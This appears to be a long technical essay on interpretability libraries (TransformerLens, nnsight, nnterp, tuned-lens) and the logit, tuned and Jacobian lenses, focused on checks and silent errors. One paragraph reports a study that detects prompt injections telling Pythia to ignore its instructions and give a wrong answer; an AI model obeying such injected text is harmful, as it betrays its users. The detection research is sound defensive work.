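The old default made the simple calculation correct, and the main reason for changing it is that the bridge's activations now match those of the original model. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on activations from Hugging Face's code should work on the bridge's activations as they are. It might not work on activations from processed weights, because processing removes the mean from the residual stream and γ from the normalised vectors.

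Weight processing can also introduce errors, as it did in the AFMoE model and can do in mixture-of-experts models. Folded weights can also cause errors in any tool that applies the final normalisation itself, because γ may be applied twice. For this reason, the tutorial for Tuned Lens, a package of trained lenses, switches off folding, which was version 2's default, when it loads GPT-2 into HookedTransformer.

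I think it is hard to fault the developers for preferring the real model's activations.

The TransformerLens migration guide describes opt-in processing as the "biggest behavioral change" in version 3 and names direct logit attribution as an analysis that depends on that processing. An attribution script that multiplies by W_U therefore needs to call enable_compatibility_mode(). However, the guide describes this call as optional for code that uses only functions that need no migration, and it lists run_with_cache, which stores activations, among those functions.

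Users lost a default that made a naive calculation correct and got a written warning instead. The change removed no tests. Users can restore the old behaviour with one call, but that call overwrites the weights, and they have to reload the model to get the raw ones back.

### Matching logits and wrong attributions

An equivalence test cannot detect a missing γ, because the omission happens later, in the arithmetic on stored activations. The bridge runs Hugging Face's final normalisation layer, which applies γ, so δ can be zero while every attribution is wrong.

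Checking that the logits match Hugging Face's can lead a researcher to choose the wrong setting. They no longer match after `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so somebody who insists on a match will choose the raw weights, on which the naive calculation fails. The mismatch arises because centring the unembedding shifts the logits. The developers' documentation attributes it to folding, which preserves them. Comparing logit differences or log-probabilities avoids the problem, since the shift cancels.

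A better check is to add up the contributions of all the components and the constant terms. Under the formula for the logit difference, the total must equal the difference that the model produced. Suppose that in the three-dimensional example the other components together write (−0.78, −0.22, 1), and that β and the biases are zero. The whole stream is then (1.22, −1.22, 0), which has a standard deviation of 1 to two decimal places. Without γ, the two contributions are 1 and −1, which add up to 0 even though the model's logit difference is −1.83, so the check reveals an error. With γ, the contributions are −1 and −0.83, which add up to the model's logit difference.

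TravisHaa (2026), in *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge*, proposed a function that stops with an error if the user has not called enable_compatibility_mode(). Larson reviewed the proposal, found no tests in it and asked for some. TravisHaa then added one that runs distilgpt2, a small relative of GPT-2, and requires the scores to add up to the model's real logit difference minus the difference in unembedding biases. (After folding, those biases include the β term.)

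The error is useful, but it may not catch every case. A user can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` with `no_processing=True`, which turns on the old hook names but leaves the weights raw. The bridge still records that it is in compatibility mode, so a guard that checked only that record would let the wrong calculation through. Adding up the contributions would expose the mistake, but TravisHaa's test does this only when developers change the library, on a model they chose. Users still have to run the check on their own model, which takes a few lines of code. Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, has a similar check.

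The sum must include every contribution to the stream: the embeddings, the MLPs, the attention heads and the bias that each attention block adds. In stack_head_results, the user can ask for a "remainder", which the function calculates by subtracting the heads from the full stream. The pieces then add up to the stream by construction, so the check still tests γ and σ but can no longer reveal a missing component. For models that squash their logits, the sum should match the logit before the squashing. Testing several pairs of tokens also helps, since an error could cancel for one pair.

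Attribution scores can add up to the correct total even if a script has swapped the names of two heads. The total also doesn't determine how to divide it among components. Each attention head can have a value bias, a constant that it adds whatever the input. Compatibility mode moves this constant into the bias of the whole attention block. A head's score can therefore differ between the two settings even when the researcher handles γ properly in both, while the scores still add up to the same logit difference.

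### What a correct attribution leaves out

The calculation holds σ fixed at its value from the original run, but σ depends on the whole stream, so removing a component changes it. In the example, although c contributes −1, removing it raises the logit difference of −1.83 by only about 0.7, even with the other components' outputs unchanged. The stream without c is (−0.78, −0.22, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.74. Dividing by this smaller σ enlarges the remaining difference from −0.83 to about −1.12.

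A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* notes that the final layer normalisation contributes to self-repair, the tendency of a model to compensate when researchers remove part of it. The example shows one way this can happen. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara et al., 2025) extends the removal of layer normalisation to GPT-2 XL. In a model with no final normalisation, σ drops out of the formula and the direct contributions are exact, but the researcher is then studying a retrained model.

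Even exact direct contributions leave out a head's indirect effect, which *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) writes as a separate term in the logits. A head that scores near zero may therefore still affect the logits a great deal.

Direct logit attribution can also mislead when the sum check passes. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao et al., 2023) describes a case in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer, where later heads consistently removed what an earlier head had written to the residual stream. When the earlier head's score was high, the part of the later heads' scores that depended on it tended to be low. A researcher who looked only at the earlier head would overestimate its influence on the prediction, because later heads cancelled much of it. The sum check would pass because the total includes both the earlier head's contribution and its removal.

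To find out whether the head matters, the researcher has to ablate it where it writes and rerun the later layers. If later heads were only erasing its output, they now have less to erase, and the logit difference may barely change. Subtracting the head's output from the final stream corrects for the change in σ, but it still measures only the direct effect because the later heads have already run.

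## Run-time and load-time checks in nnsight and nnterp

To ablate a head and rerun the later layers, a researcher has to change an activation while the model is running. The code that does this can be wrong even when the library has loaded the right model and the later arithmetic is correct. nnsight once checked such code by default but now leaves the check to the user. nnterp, which Dumas built on top of nnsight, runs its own checks each time a user loads a model.

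### How nnsight runs an intervention

In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight recorded the code in a trace block as an "intervention graph" instead of running it straight away. The graph lists the values the experiment reads, the operations it applies to them and where it writes the results. To double the output of layer 5, for example, the graph needs a link that reads the output, a node that multiplies it by two and a link that writes the product back. When the block ended, nnsight either joined the graph to the model's own computation and ran the two together, or sent the graph to the remote service NDIF to run.

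The joined graph must not contain a loop. Within a single run, a researcher can use layer 5's output to change layer 20 but not the reverse, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

Since version 0.5, nnsight has run the user's code directly. The *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual for AI coding agents from the team that runs NDIF and maintains nnsight, explains the new design. nnsight extracts the code from the block and runs it in a separate thread. When the code accesses the output of layer 5, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. A PyTorch hook then passes the real tensor to the thread, and the model pauses while the user's code reads or changes it.

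The ban on loops is now a rule that code must access layers in the order the model runs them. Code that accesses layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already passed layer 2. nnsight's package page for version 0.6.2 lists the resulting error as "OutOfOrderError". Users don't have to turn this execution check on.

### Running code on placeholder tensors

PyTorch can run code on "fake" tensors, which have a shape and a data type but hold no numbers. Multiplying a fake 10 × 768 matrix by a fake 768 × 50,257 one takes almost no time or memory and gives a fake 10 × 50,257 matrix.

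nnsight used fake tensors in two options, scan and validate. With scan on, it passed a fake input through the model to learn the shape of every module's input and output. With validate on, it tried each of the user's operations on those fake values while recording the graph. An impossible operation therefore failed at the line that contained it, before the real model ran.

This catches a vector of the wrong length, a mismatched data type or an index that does not exist. The guide's example zeroes position 10 in GPT-2's first layer for the prompt "Hello". Positions count from zero, so the prompt would need at least eleven tokens, and "Hello" has far fewer.

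Scanning saves time but rarely prevents a wrong result, because an operation with an impossible shape would also fail later on real tensors. The time saved is trivial for GPT-2 on a laptop, but it matters more to someone who would otherwise queue for a shared copy of a 405-billion-parameter model before discovering a typing error.

A check with fake tensors cannot detect a mistake that leaves the tensor shapes valid, such as the ablation of the wrong head in the TransformerLens notebook. It also misses code that changes the wrong token, as long as that token exists.

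In a subtler example from the guide, a researcher saves a layer's output as "before", sets the layer to zero in place, and saves the output again as "after". The two are identical because both names refer to the same tensor, which now holds zeros. Someone comparing them would conclude that the ablation had done nothing. Copying the tensor before changing it prevents this, but the shapes are correct with or without the copy, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

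The library's own code can contain mistakes of this kind. Version 0.5.14 of nnsight, from January 2026, fixed a bug that wrongly overwrote attention masks when nnsight batched prompts, according to its release notes. An attention mask tells the model which tokens to ignore, and it can have the right shape even when its entries are wrong.

Placeholders also cannot show whether a condition is true when it depends on a tensor's values. For example, if the code zeroes a layer only when its largest activation exceeds 5, a fake tensor has no values to compare with 5.

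### Off by default since version 0.3

Version 0.3.0, released on 29 August 2024, turned both options off by default. NDIF's *Changelog* (2024) lists this among the breaking changes without giving a reason, and the maintainers do not seem to have published one elsewhere.

There are two plausible reasons, though both are guesses. Scanning adds an extra pass to every trace, which slows down anyone patching thousands of activations in a loop. The same release also introduced interventions that run only if a condition is true, and these work poorly with placeholders.

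The check itself still exists. Version 0.3.0 added a separate scanning context, and users now validate an intervention by putting it inside a `model.scan()` block. The release notes for versions 0.5.6 to 0.5.15 list no further changes to the check.

The advice to use scanning as a test has become harder to find. An April 2026 copy of the guide has a section called "Scanning and Validation". The package page for version 0.6.2 describes scanning only as a way to look up shapes, and nnsight's page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, shortens this to "`scan()` for shapes".

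The redesign has made the loss of the default less serious. Under the old design, validate had the advantage of raising errors at the user's own line. nnsight now rebuilds error messages to point to that line even without a scan. For example, if a user requests layer 100 of a twelve-layer model, the message identifies the line containing the request.

In version 0.5.14, the developers also limited the project's automatic test runs to two files, to make them faster. The same release added test files for error handling, remote execution and a fixed bug, but none of these is among the two, so the automatic runs would have skipped them. The project therefore gained tests while the share that ran automatically fell, though the developers could still run the others by hand.

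### When a tuple became a tensor

A change in Hugging Face's Transformers library could break an experiment without raising an error. In older versions, many models' layers returned a tuple with the activations as its first item, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. Dumas reports that from version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned the activations directly as a tensor.

In Python, `output[0]` returns the first item if `output` is a tuple and the first slice if it is a tensor. Suppose a researcher runs four prompts of ten tokens each through a model that represents each token with 768 numbers. The activations have the shape (4, 10, 768). Before the change, `output[0]` returned the activations for all four prompts. Now it returns a tensor of shape (10, 768), which holds the activations for only the first prompt. Python raises no error because the indexing is valid in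 both cases.

The consequences depend on what the researcher does next:

| Code | With a tuple | With a plain tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes the layer for all four prompts | Zeroes it for the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of every prompt | Zeroes the last of the 768 numbers at every token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Zeroes the last token of every prompt | Stops with an error, because the tensor has only two dimensions |

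The second and third lines mean the same thing when the layer returns a tuple, so whether the researcher noticed the change could depend on which of the two they usually wrote.

A silent failure can look like a weak effect. Suppose adding a vector to the layer's output raises the logit of some word by 2 on each prompt. If the code changes only the first of the four prompts, the average increase is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and the researcher would report a quarter of the true effect. A test on a single prompt could miss the fault, because the first line of the table works correctly in that case.

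Other uses would probably fail soon afterwards. Someone collecting the last token's activations to train a probe would expect a 4 × 768 matrix but get ten numbers, which most probe-training code would reject.

Scanning offers little protection when `output` changes from a tuple to a plain tensor. The guide's scanning example looks up the last dimension of `output[0]`, which is 768 both before and after the change. Its validation example zeroes position 10. When the output is a tuple, this correctly fails on "Hello", which is too short to have a position 10, but when the output is a plain tensor, the same line passes and zeroes one of the 768 numbers at each token. A user could find the problem by scanning and comparing the full shape with the expected one, but would need a reason to check.

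An equivalence test would not help either, because the model computes the same activations and logits as before and only the container around a layer's result has changed.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in "many interpretability experiments", but does not name or count them. The problem has since spread beyond Qwen and Llama to GPT-2. nnsight's package page for version 0.6.2 describes GPT-2's layers as returning tuples, while the page for 0.8.4 describes them as returning plain tensors and uses `output[:]` in its examples. Assigning to `output[:]` raises an error if the output is a tuple, so new code fails visibly on an old installation, but old code may fail silently on a new one.

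### What nnterp tests when a model loads

The nnterp library, which Dumas described in a November 2025 paper, gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. `layers_output[5]` therefore returns the output of layer 5 as a tensor in any supported model, even if the model's own code returns a tuple. Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp, although access to attention probabilities was unfinished for four of them.

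When a user loads a model, nnterp first checks that it can find the expected modules under their new names. It then checks that each layer's output has the shape (batch size, number of tokens, width). For example, an output of shape (10, 768) from four prompts would fail this check. Dumas reports that the load-time tests caught the tuple change on the first day.

Another test checks that the attention probabilities for each token, which are the weights a head gives to earlier tokens, sum to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens sum to 3, but the softmax function turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to 1. The test would therefore catch a hook that read the scores before the softmax, but not one that read another layer's probabilities, since those also sum to 1.

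nnterp also changes an activation and checks that the model's output changes. This catches a hook that hands the user a copy, which the user could edit without affecting the model at all. It cannot show that the edit went to the intended place, because almost any edit would change the output.

The last test in Dumas's list covers skipping a layer, which means passing on the previous layer's output in place of the skipped layer's. Dumas says only that the test verifies that skips "preserve causality", which presumably means that later layers compute with the substituted value.

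Not all of these tests run on every load. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing*, which documents nnterp's checks, describes the intervention test only for attention probabilities. Access to those is off by default because it requires a slower way of computing attention. Going by that description, an ordinary load checks names and shapes but may never try an intervention. nnterp also skips some tests when the user tells it not to load the weights immediately.

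According to its documentation, nnterp cannot guarantee that the model uses the attention probabilities exactly as the user sees them, because the model may transform them again after nnterp reads them. Users can check this by printing the relevant source code. nnterp also cannot guarantee perfect compatibility with Hugging Face, because the renaming may make some edge cases behave differently. Dumas is less careful on nnterp's package page, promising that using the original implementations ensures "perfect compatibility".

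Dumas also warns in the paper that subtle bugs may remain in the attention hooks or module identification. The attention hooks depend on variable names in Hugging Face's code, so they can break when somebody renames a variable.

Users can accidentally bypass the protection. The original module names still work in nnterp, and `layers[5].output` returns the underlying layer's raw output, which may be a tuple or a tensor. nnsight's function for storing many activations at once also returns raw outputs. Dumas lists a helper for this among the features still to be written.

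The timing of nnterp's tests suits the fault that motivated them. The tuple change came from an update to another library, so code that had passed every test in June could go wrong in August without anybody editing it. TransformerLens's developers test its adapters and publish the results, as Larson describes, whereas nnterp's tests run on the user's machine, with the library versions installed there. nnterp also warns users if nobody has tested their combination of nnsight and Transformers versions, and provides a command to run the full suite.

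That command can test a tiny model of the same architecture in place of the real one, which is reasonable because names and shapes do not depend on what the model has learned. The documentation goes a little further, saying that even for an untested architecture, "if it loads successfully, it's probably working correctly".

### A patch that passes every check

The nnsight guide includes a short example of activation patching. It copies the activation at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in", at one of GPT-2's middle layers, to the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". The shapes match and the modules exist. If the layer is the intended one and the edit reaches the model, every check in nnsight and nnterp passes.

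If the model still predicts "Rome", this layer may nonetheless represent the landmark, because the patch replaced only the activation at the word "in". At that depth, the model may still hold the information at the tokens for "Colosseum" and move it to the last token in a later layer. To find out, the researcher has to patch those tokens as well, and no check on the code would show that this is necessary.

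Like scan and validate, nnterp's load-time tests check only execution. They don't compare the model's logits with Hugging Face's, because nnterp runs Hugging Face's own code. They also don't test faithfulness, because they run before the researcher has made any claim about the model.

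## The logit lens and tuned lens: readouts and their causal tests

nnterp includes a logit lens, so a researcher can get a prediction from every layer of a model soon after installing it. The output is a list of words for each layer, and it is tempting to read it as a record of the model working towards its answer. That reading is justified only if the later layers use the information that the lens picks up. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested this for an improved version of the method. Their package included code for the test, but its documentation covers only loading, training, evaluating and plotting lenses.

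### The logit lens and where it fails

If h is the residual stream after some middle layer, LN the final normalisation and W_U the unembedding matrix, the model computes

logits = LN(h + the sum of the later layers' outputs) W_U

The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

LogitLens(h) = LN(h) W_U

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020, after finding that the predictions it extracts from GPT-2 move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. A year later, nostalgebraist found that it didn't work on the GPT-Neo models. Running the model's last layer before unembedding helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens gives no interpretable prediction for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

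They found similar trouble with BLOOM and with OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half of the layers, the lens's top prediction was often the input token at that position. For "The Colosseum is in", the lens would print "in" at the last position, so a researcher would learn nothing about which location the model was predicting.

The lens can also be biased even when its predictions look sensible. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them,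 on a geometric average. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and those of Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, is only 0.0068 bits.

A bias this large undermines the idea that each layer revises the model's beliefs based on new evidence. If the lens assigns too little probability to certain words at layer 10 on almost every text, their probability will predictably rise at later layers, regardless of the text.

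### Different layers, different coordinates

The unembedding matrix is trained to decode the last layer's output, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and no normalisation, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". Suppose also that a middle layer represents the answer "Paris" as (0, 1), and a later layer adds (1, −1), which turns it into (1, 0). The model correctly predicts "Paris", but the logit lens applied to the middle layer gives "Rome".

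Belrose and colleagues find that real models depart from the assumptions behind the logit lens in several ways. The later layers' outputs may have a nonzero average, which the model can come to rely on as a constant but the lens leaves out. A few dimensions of the residual stream also have extremely high variance, and they appear at some layers but not others. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. Even when those two are excluded, the correlations among dimensions differ more between layers that are further apart, and they often change sharply at the last layer.

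### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a matrix A and a constant vector b before the logit lens, with a separate pair for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

In the two-dimensional example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens would correctly read "Paris". Belrose and colleagues call each pair a translator.

Training adjusts the translators and leaves the model unchanged. Each translator starts as the identity, which makes it an ordinary logit lens, and is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction, not the actual next token, so correcting the model's mistakes does not lower the loss. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. A full set of translators takes less than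 an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. Tuned lenses also worked well on fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on. When applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than one trained on Vicuna. The two lenses did not differ significantly on a set of chat conversations. A package can therefore reasonably distribute trained lenses, since users may not need a new one for every variant of a model.

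### Why a close match is not enough

Training rewards the translator for predicting the model's output by any means available to an affine map. Two things can go wrong.

The translator may use information that the model's later layers don't use. Suppose an activation records both that a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower and that it is in French. Both facts make "Paris" more likely in ordinary text. The translator might use the language even if the later layers use only the landmark. It would still match the model's output well on average, because the two facts usually occur together.

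The translator may also perform a step that the model has not yet performed. Suppose the activation encodes only that the country is France, and a later layer looks up the capital. An affine map can send the "France" direction to the "Paris" direction, so the lens prints "Paris" several layers before the model computes it. The translator can only get so far ahead, because it works on one token position at a time and cannot fetch information from other positions as an attention head would. But changing coordinates and looking up a capital can both be matrix multiplications, so the formula doesn't distinguish translation from computation. Later lenses that fit a matrix to each layer, such as the Jacobian lens, have the same ambiguity.

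Some uses of a lens don't depend on how it performs in causal tests. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They then applied a standard outlier detector to the changes in the lens's predictions from layer to layer. The detector separated attacked from normal prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of the tasks.

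Anyone can check such a detector by counting its mistakes, but its success is weak evidence about what the lens reads. A baseline without the lens, which measured only how unusual the middle layer's activations were, did just as well on those five tasks.

### Finding the directions that matter to the lens

Belrose and colleagues designed a causal test for the first problem. If the tuned lens depends heavily on some direction in the residual stream, the model's output should depend on it too. In the example above, erasing the "written in French" direction would change the lens's output but not the model's.

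To find the directions on which the lens depends, they introduced a method called causal basis extraction. It uses mean ablation, which replaces the activation's component along a direction with that component's average over a dataset. For a direction v of length 1, the erased activation is

r(h, v) = h + [(average h − h)·v] v

Replacing the component along v with its average is safer here than setting it to zero. If the component is always about 10, it may act as a constant in the lens. Setting it to zero would then badly distort the output and make the direction look informative, whereas replacing 10.3 with the average of 10 would change almost nothing.

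The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure:

influence(v) = average of KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(r(h, v)) )

The method then goes as follows:

1. Search for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, using a batch of 131,072 tokens.
2. Search for the next most influential direction among those at right angles to the directions already found, and repeat.
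3. Sort the directions by influence, because the search does not always find the best one first.
4. Run the model on new text and erase one of the directions from the residual stream at the same layer, at every token position. Let the later layers run as usual.
5. Measure how much the model's final output changes, again as a KL divergence, and repeat for the other directions.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence of a direction on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the directions in the same order. If the lens relied on information that the model ignores, some directions would have a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, but none did.

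The model was sensitive to more directions than the lens was. Even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This is unsurprising, since a later attention head can use information that is irrelevant to the next word at the current position.

Some of the correlation may simply reflect how much activations vary along each direction. Mean ablation changes an activation most along the directions where activations vary most, and a large change is likely to disturb anything that reads the residual stream. Comparing 0.89 with the correlation for directions chosen only for their variance would show how much is due to the lens.

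The choice of erasure method may also matter. Causal basis extraction builds on amnesic probing, an older technique that erases a piece of information and checks whether the model gets worse. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that two newer erasure methods remove information in a more targeted way.

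The test does not address the second problem. If the lens retrieves the capital of France before the model does, erasing the "France" direction ruins both outputs, so the lens passes the test. The test therefore supports the claim that the lens relies on information the model uses, but not the stronger claim that the model has already computed the word the lens prints.

### Do the lens and the model change in the same way?

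A direction could matter to both the lens and the model but push them towards different words. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran another test, of what they call stimulus-response alignment. They change an activation and record how the lens's log-probabilities move (the stimulus, S) and how the model's final log-probabilities move (the response, R). The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

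alignment = ⟨S, R⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖R‖)

It is 1 if both outputs shift in the same proportions, 0 if the shifts are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The brackets stand for a weighted product in which tokens to which the model assigns higher probability count for more.

Suppose there are three equally weighted tokens, and an intervention changes the lens's log-probabilities by (1, −1, 0) and the model's by (2, −1, −1). The dot product of the changes is 3 and their lengths are √2 and √6, so the alignment is about 0.87. Both changes raise the first token's log-probability, but the lens lowers only the second token's, while the model lowers the second and third equally.

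The intervention in this test replaces the values along the ten most influential directions together, using values from a different, randomly chosen text so that they are ones the model produces naturally. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth, as expected when fewer layers remain between the change and the output. It was also "somewhat higher" for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens's improvement in perplexity much more strongly. The two scales are not comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a close match with the model's output as a substitute for the causal test.

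High alignment is also limited evidence. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching a subspace, a small set of directions, can change a model's behaviour as intended and still give a misleading picture of the mechanism. The alignment test patches a subspace of ten directions. A high score shows that the lens and the model respond similarly to that patch, but the model may not normally carry its prediction in those directions.

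### What the tuned-lens package contains

According to Ecosyste.ms, the package's repository dates from 3 October 2022, about five months before the paper, so the package did not begin as a tidied-up version of finished research code. Researchers at EleutherAI and FAR AI, two non-profit research organisations, developed it together.

All eight releases of the tuned-lens package came out within about four months, from 13 March to 18 July 2023, according to piwheels' *tuned-lens* (2023). The developers withdrew three of them. PyPI's *Tuned Lens*, the package's page on Python's main package site, gives a reason for only one withdrawal, which is that the release was "broken and cannot be imported". The latest release is still version 0.2.0.

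The clearest evidence of what the package contained is the piwheels (2023) build log for version 0.0.5, dated 19 April 2023, which lists every file. The list includes a folder named `causal`, with files for ablation and for subspaces, and a script named `cbe.py`, evidently after causal basis extraction. It also includes a test file for the subspace code. The developers therefore packaged the method behind the paper's causal test.

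The documentation is much narrower. The menu of FAR AI's *Tuned Lens* (2023) lists reference pages for the lenses, the unembedding, plotting and loading trained lenses. The function index has no entry for extracting or erasing causal directions.

| Part of the paper's work | Files in version 0.0.5 | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Training lenses | `train_loop.py` | Tutorial with commands |
| Evaluating lenses | `eval_loop.py` | Tutorial with commands |
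| Plotting predictions | `plotting` folder | Reference pages and tutorials |
| Detecting anomalies | `anomaly.py` in the `stats` folder | None |
| Causal basis extraction | `causal` folder and `cbe.py` | None |

The developers included the causal code in the package rather than leaving it in a separate research repository, but they didn't document it. The missing documentation isn't evidence that they removed the code in a later release, and there is no other sign that they did. The file list confirms the code's presence only in version 0.0.5, but anyone who installs 0.2.0 can look for the `causal` folder.

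The reference pages leave out the whole `stats` folder as well as the causal test, so the developers did not single out the test for neglect. The description of version 0.0.4 on PyPI and the current description both offer "a simple interface for training and evaluating tuned lenses", so the package's description did not narrow over time either. EleutherAI's *tuned-lens* page comes closer to acknowledging the rest of the package. It mentions "other tools for extracting, manipulating, and studying" a model's representations, but does not explain how to use them.

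One plausible reason for the omission is the amount of computation required, though the developers do not give a reason. Belrose and colleagues call causal basis extraction "computationally intensive", because it searches for one direction at a time and each layer has as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Pythia 410M has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions, so analyzing it completely would take more than 24,000 searches. A user could instead extract only the ten most influential directions, as the alignment test does, at a few layers.

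This test is otherwise unusually easy to package. It needs only a model, a lens and a sample of ordinary text, so the same code works for any lens. But it assesses the lens as a whole, so a lens that passes can still give a misleading readout on a particular prompt.

### Where the tutorials lead

FAR AI's tutorial *Training and evaluating lenses* shows how to download a dataset, then train, evaluate and share a lens. The evaluation command runs on 16.4 million tokens, the same number Belrose and colleagues used to evaluate their lenses. A user who follows the tutorial therefore repeats the paper's evaluation at its original scale but doesn't run its causal experiments.

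Under the instructions for sharing a lens, contributors provide the model's name, the dataset, the training command and, ideally, a link to the training log, but they aren't asked for a causal result. The numbers above come from two small Pythia models, while the shared collection includes lenses for models as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, so people who download the lenses for larger models are assuming that the result carries over.

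In another tutorial, FAR AI's *Comparing prediction trajectories*, the user replaces "Ring" with "Model" in Tolkien's verse beginning "One Ring to rule them all" and plots where the lens's predictions differ. The tutorial ends by proposing that there is an induction head at layer 9 of Pythia 160M. (An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps to repeat what came after it.)

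The plot is a fair reason to suspect a single attention head at layer 9, but the user has changed only the prompt, which alters activations throughout the model. The difference could also first become readable at layer 9 because of that layer's MLP, or because several heads acted together. Ablating the layer's heads one by one would test the idea, but the tutorial does not do this.

The tutorial that combines Tuned Lens with TransformerLens does intervene on the model. It studies how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1221 to 12", where the last two digits of the end year should be greater than 21. The user sets the layer 9 MLP's output to zero and uses both lenses to see how the balance between a possible year and an impossible one changes at each layer.

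This tests a claim about the MLP and assumes the lens works. The ablation may make the lens less reliable, because the lens's translators were trained on activations from the intact model. The tutorial suggests swapping in activations from a sentence where the war starts in 1201 as an alternative to zeroing, and includes a question about why readers might prefer this. A user could also adapt the code for the missing test by replacing the hook that zeroes the MLP with one that erases a single direction from the residual stream, then comparing the effects on the lens and on the model.

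The stated objectives of COAI Research's *Tutorial 2* similarly include training a tuned lens, comparing it with the logit lens and interpreting the translators, but not running a causal test.

### A check that the developers withdrew

A trained lens fits a particular model, so loading it with the wrong one can produce nonsense. The developers once guarded against this by adding the model's exact revision and a hash of its unembedding matrix to the settings of each lens in the Hugging Face collection. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the matrix does. Recording these details serves a similar purpose to an equivalence test, although it doesn't compare outputs.

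A later change, recorded in Hugging Face's *tuned-lens*, removed the unembedding hashes from lenses for GPT-2, OPT and EleutherAI's models. Its message was "Remove broken unembeding hashes", with no details of what was broken. The library lost a check, but apparently one that didn't work. Exact hashes are a brittle check in any case, because loading a model in 16-bit precision or centring the unembedding changes the hash without making the lens useless. The LLaMA lens also worked well on Vicuna, which has a different unembedding matrix.

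### Logit lens helpers in TransformerLens and nnterp

A library that offers only the formula for the plain logit lens leaves out less, because the method did not originally come with a causal test. nostalgebraist's evidence was the way predictions converged in GPT-2, and Belrose and colleagues' paper made the causal comparison three years later.

TransformerLens's closest equivalent to a one-line logit lens helper is `accumulated_resid`, which can return the normalised residual stream after each layer for the user to multiply by W_U. With folded weights, the user must also add the unembedding bias, because omitting it can change the ranking of the predicted tokens. The tuned-lens package provides a ready-made `LogitLens` class that works on activations stored by TransformerLens. Neither tool tests whether the model uses the information the lens shows.

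Dumas presents nnterp's logit lens as one of several methods that "work across all supported models", which include BLOOM and OPT. The code does run on both families, and the load-time checks can all pass. But Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often repeats the input token in these families, and Dumas's paper does not mention the problem.

A user can easily detect this failure without a causal experiment by running the lens on a page of ordinary text and counting, for each layer, how often its top prediction is the token the model has just read. If this happens in most layers, the tuned lens is a better choice, provided somebody has trained one for the model.

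## The Jacobian lens: what the paper tested and what the code provides

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, together with code for it. The announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), also links to a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. Within weeks, other people were fitting the lens to open models and writing their own versions of it. The evidence for the method comes from experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues changed activations inside Anthropic's Claude models and recorded how the answers changed. The documented part of the code reads activations but does not change them.

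### An average derivative

A tuned lens learns whatever map best predicts the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues instead measure how the final residual stream responds when an earlier activation changes slightly. A Jacobian is the table of those responses, with a row for each number in the final stream and a column for each number in the earlier activation. For an activation at layer l and position t, and a final stream at the same or a later position t′, the lens matrix is

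Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average runs over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

JacobianLens(h) = LN(Jₗ h) W_U

With the identity matrix in place of Jₗ, this is the logit lens.

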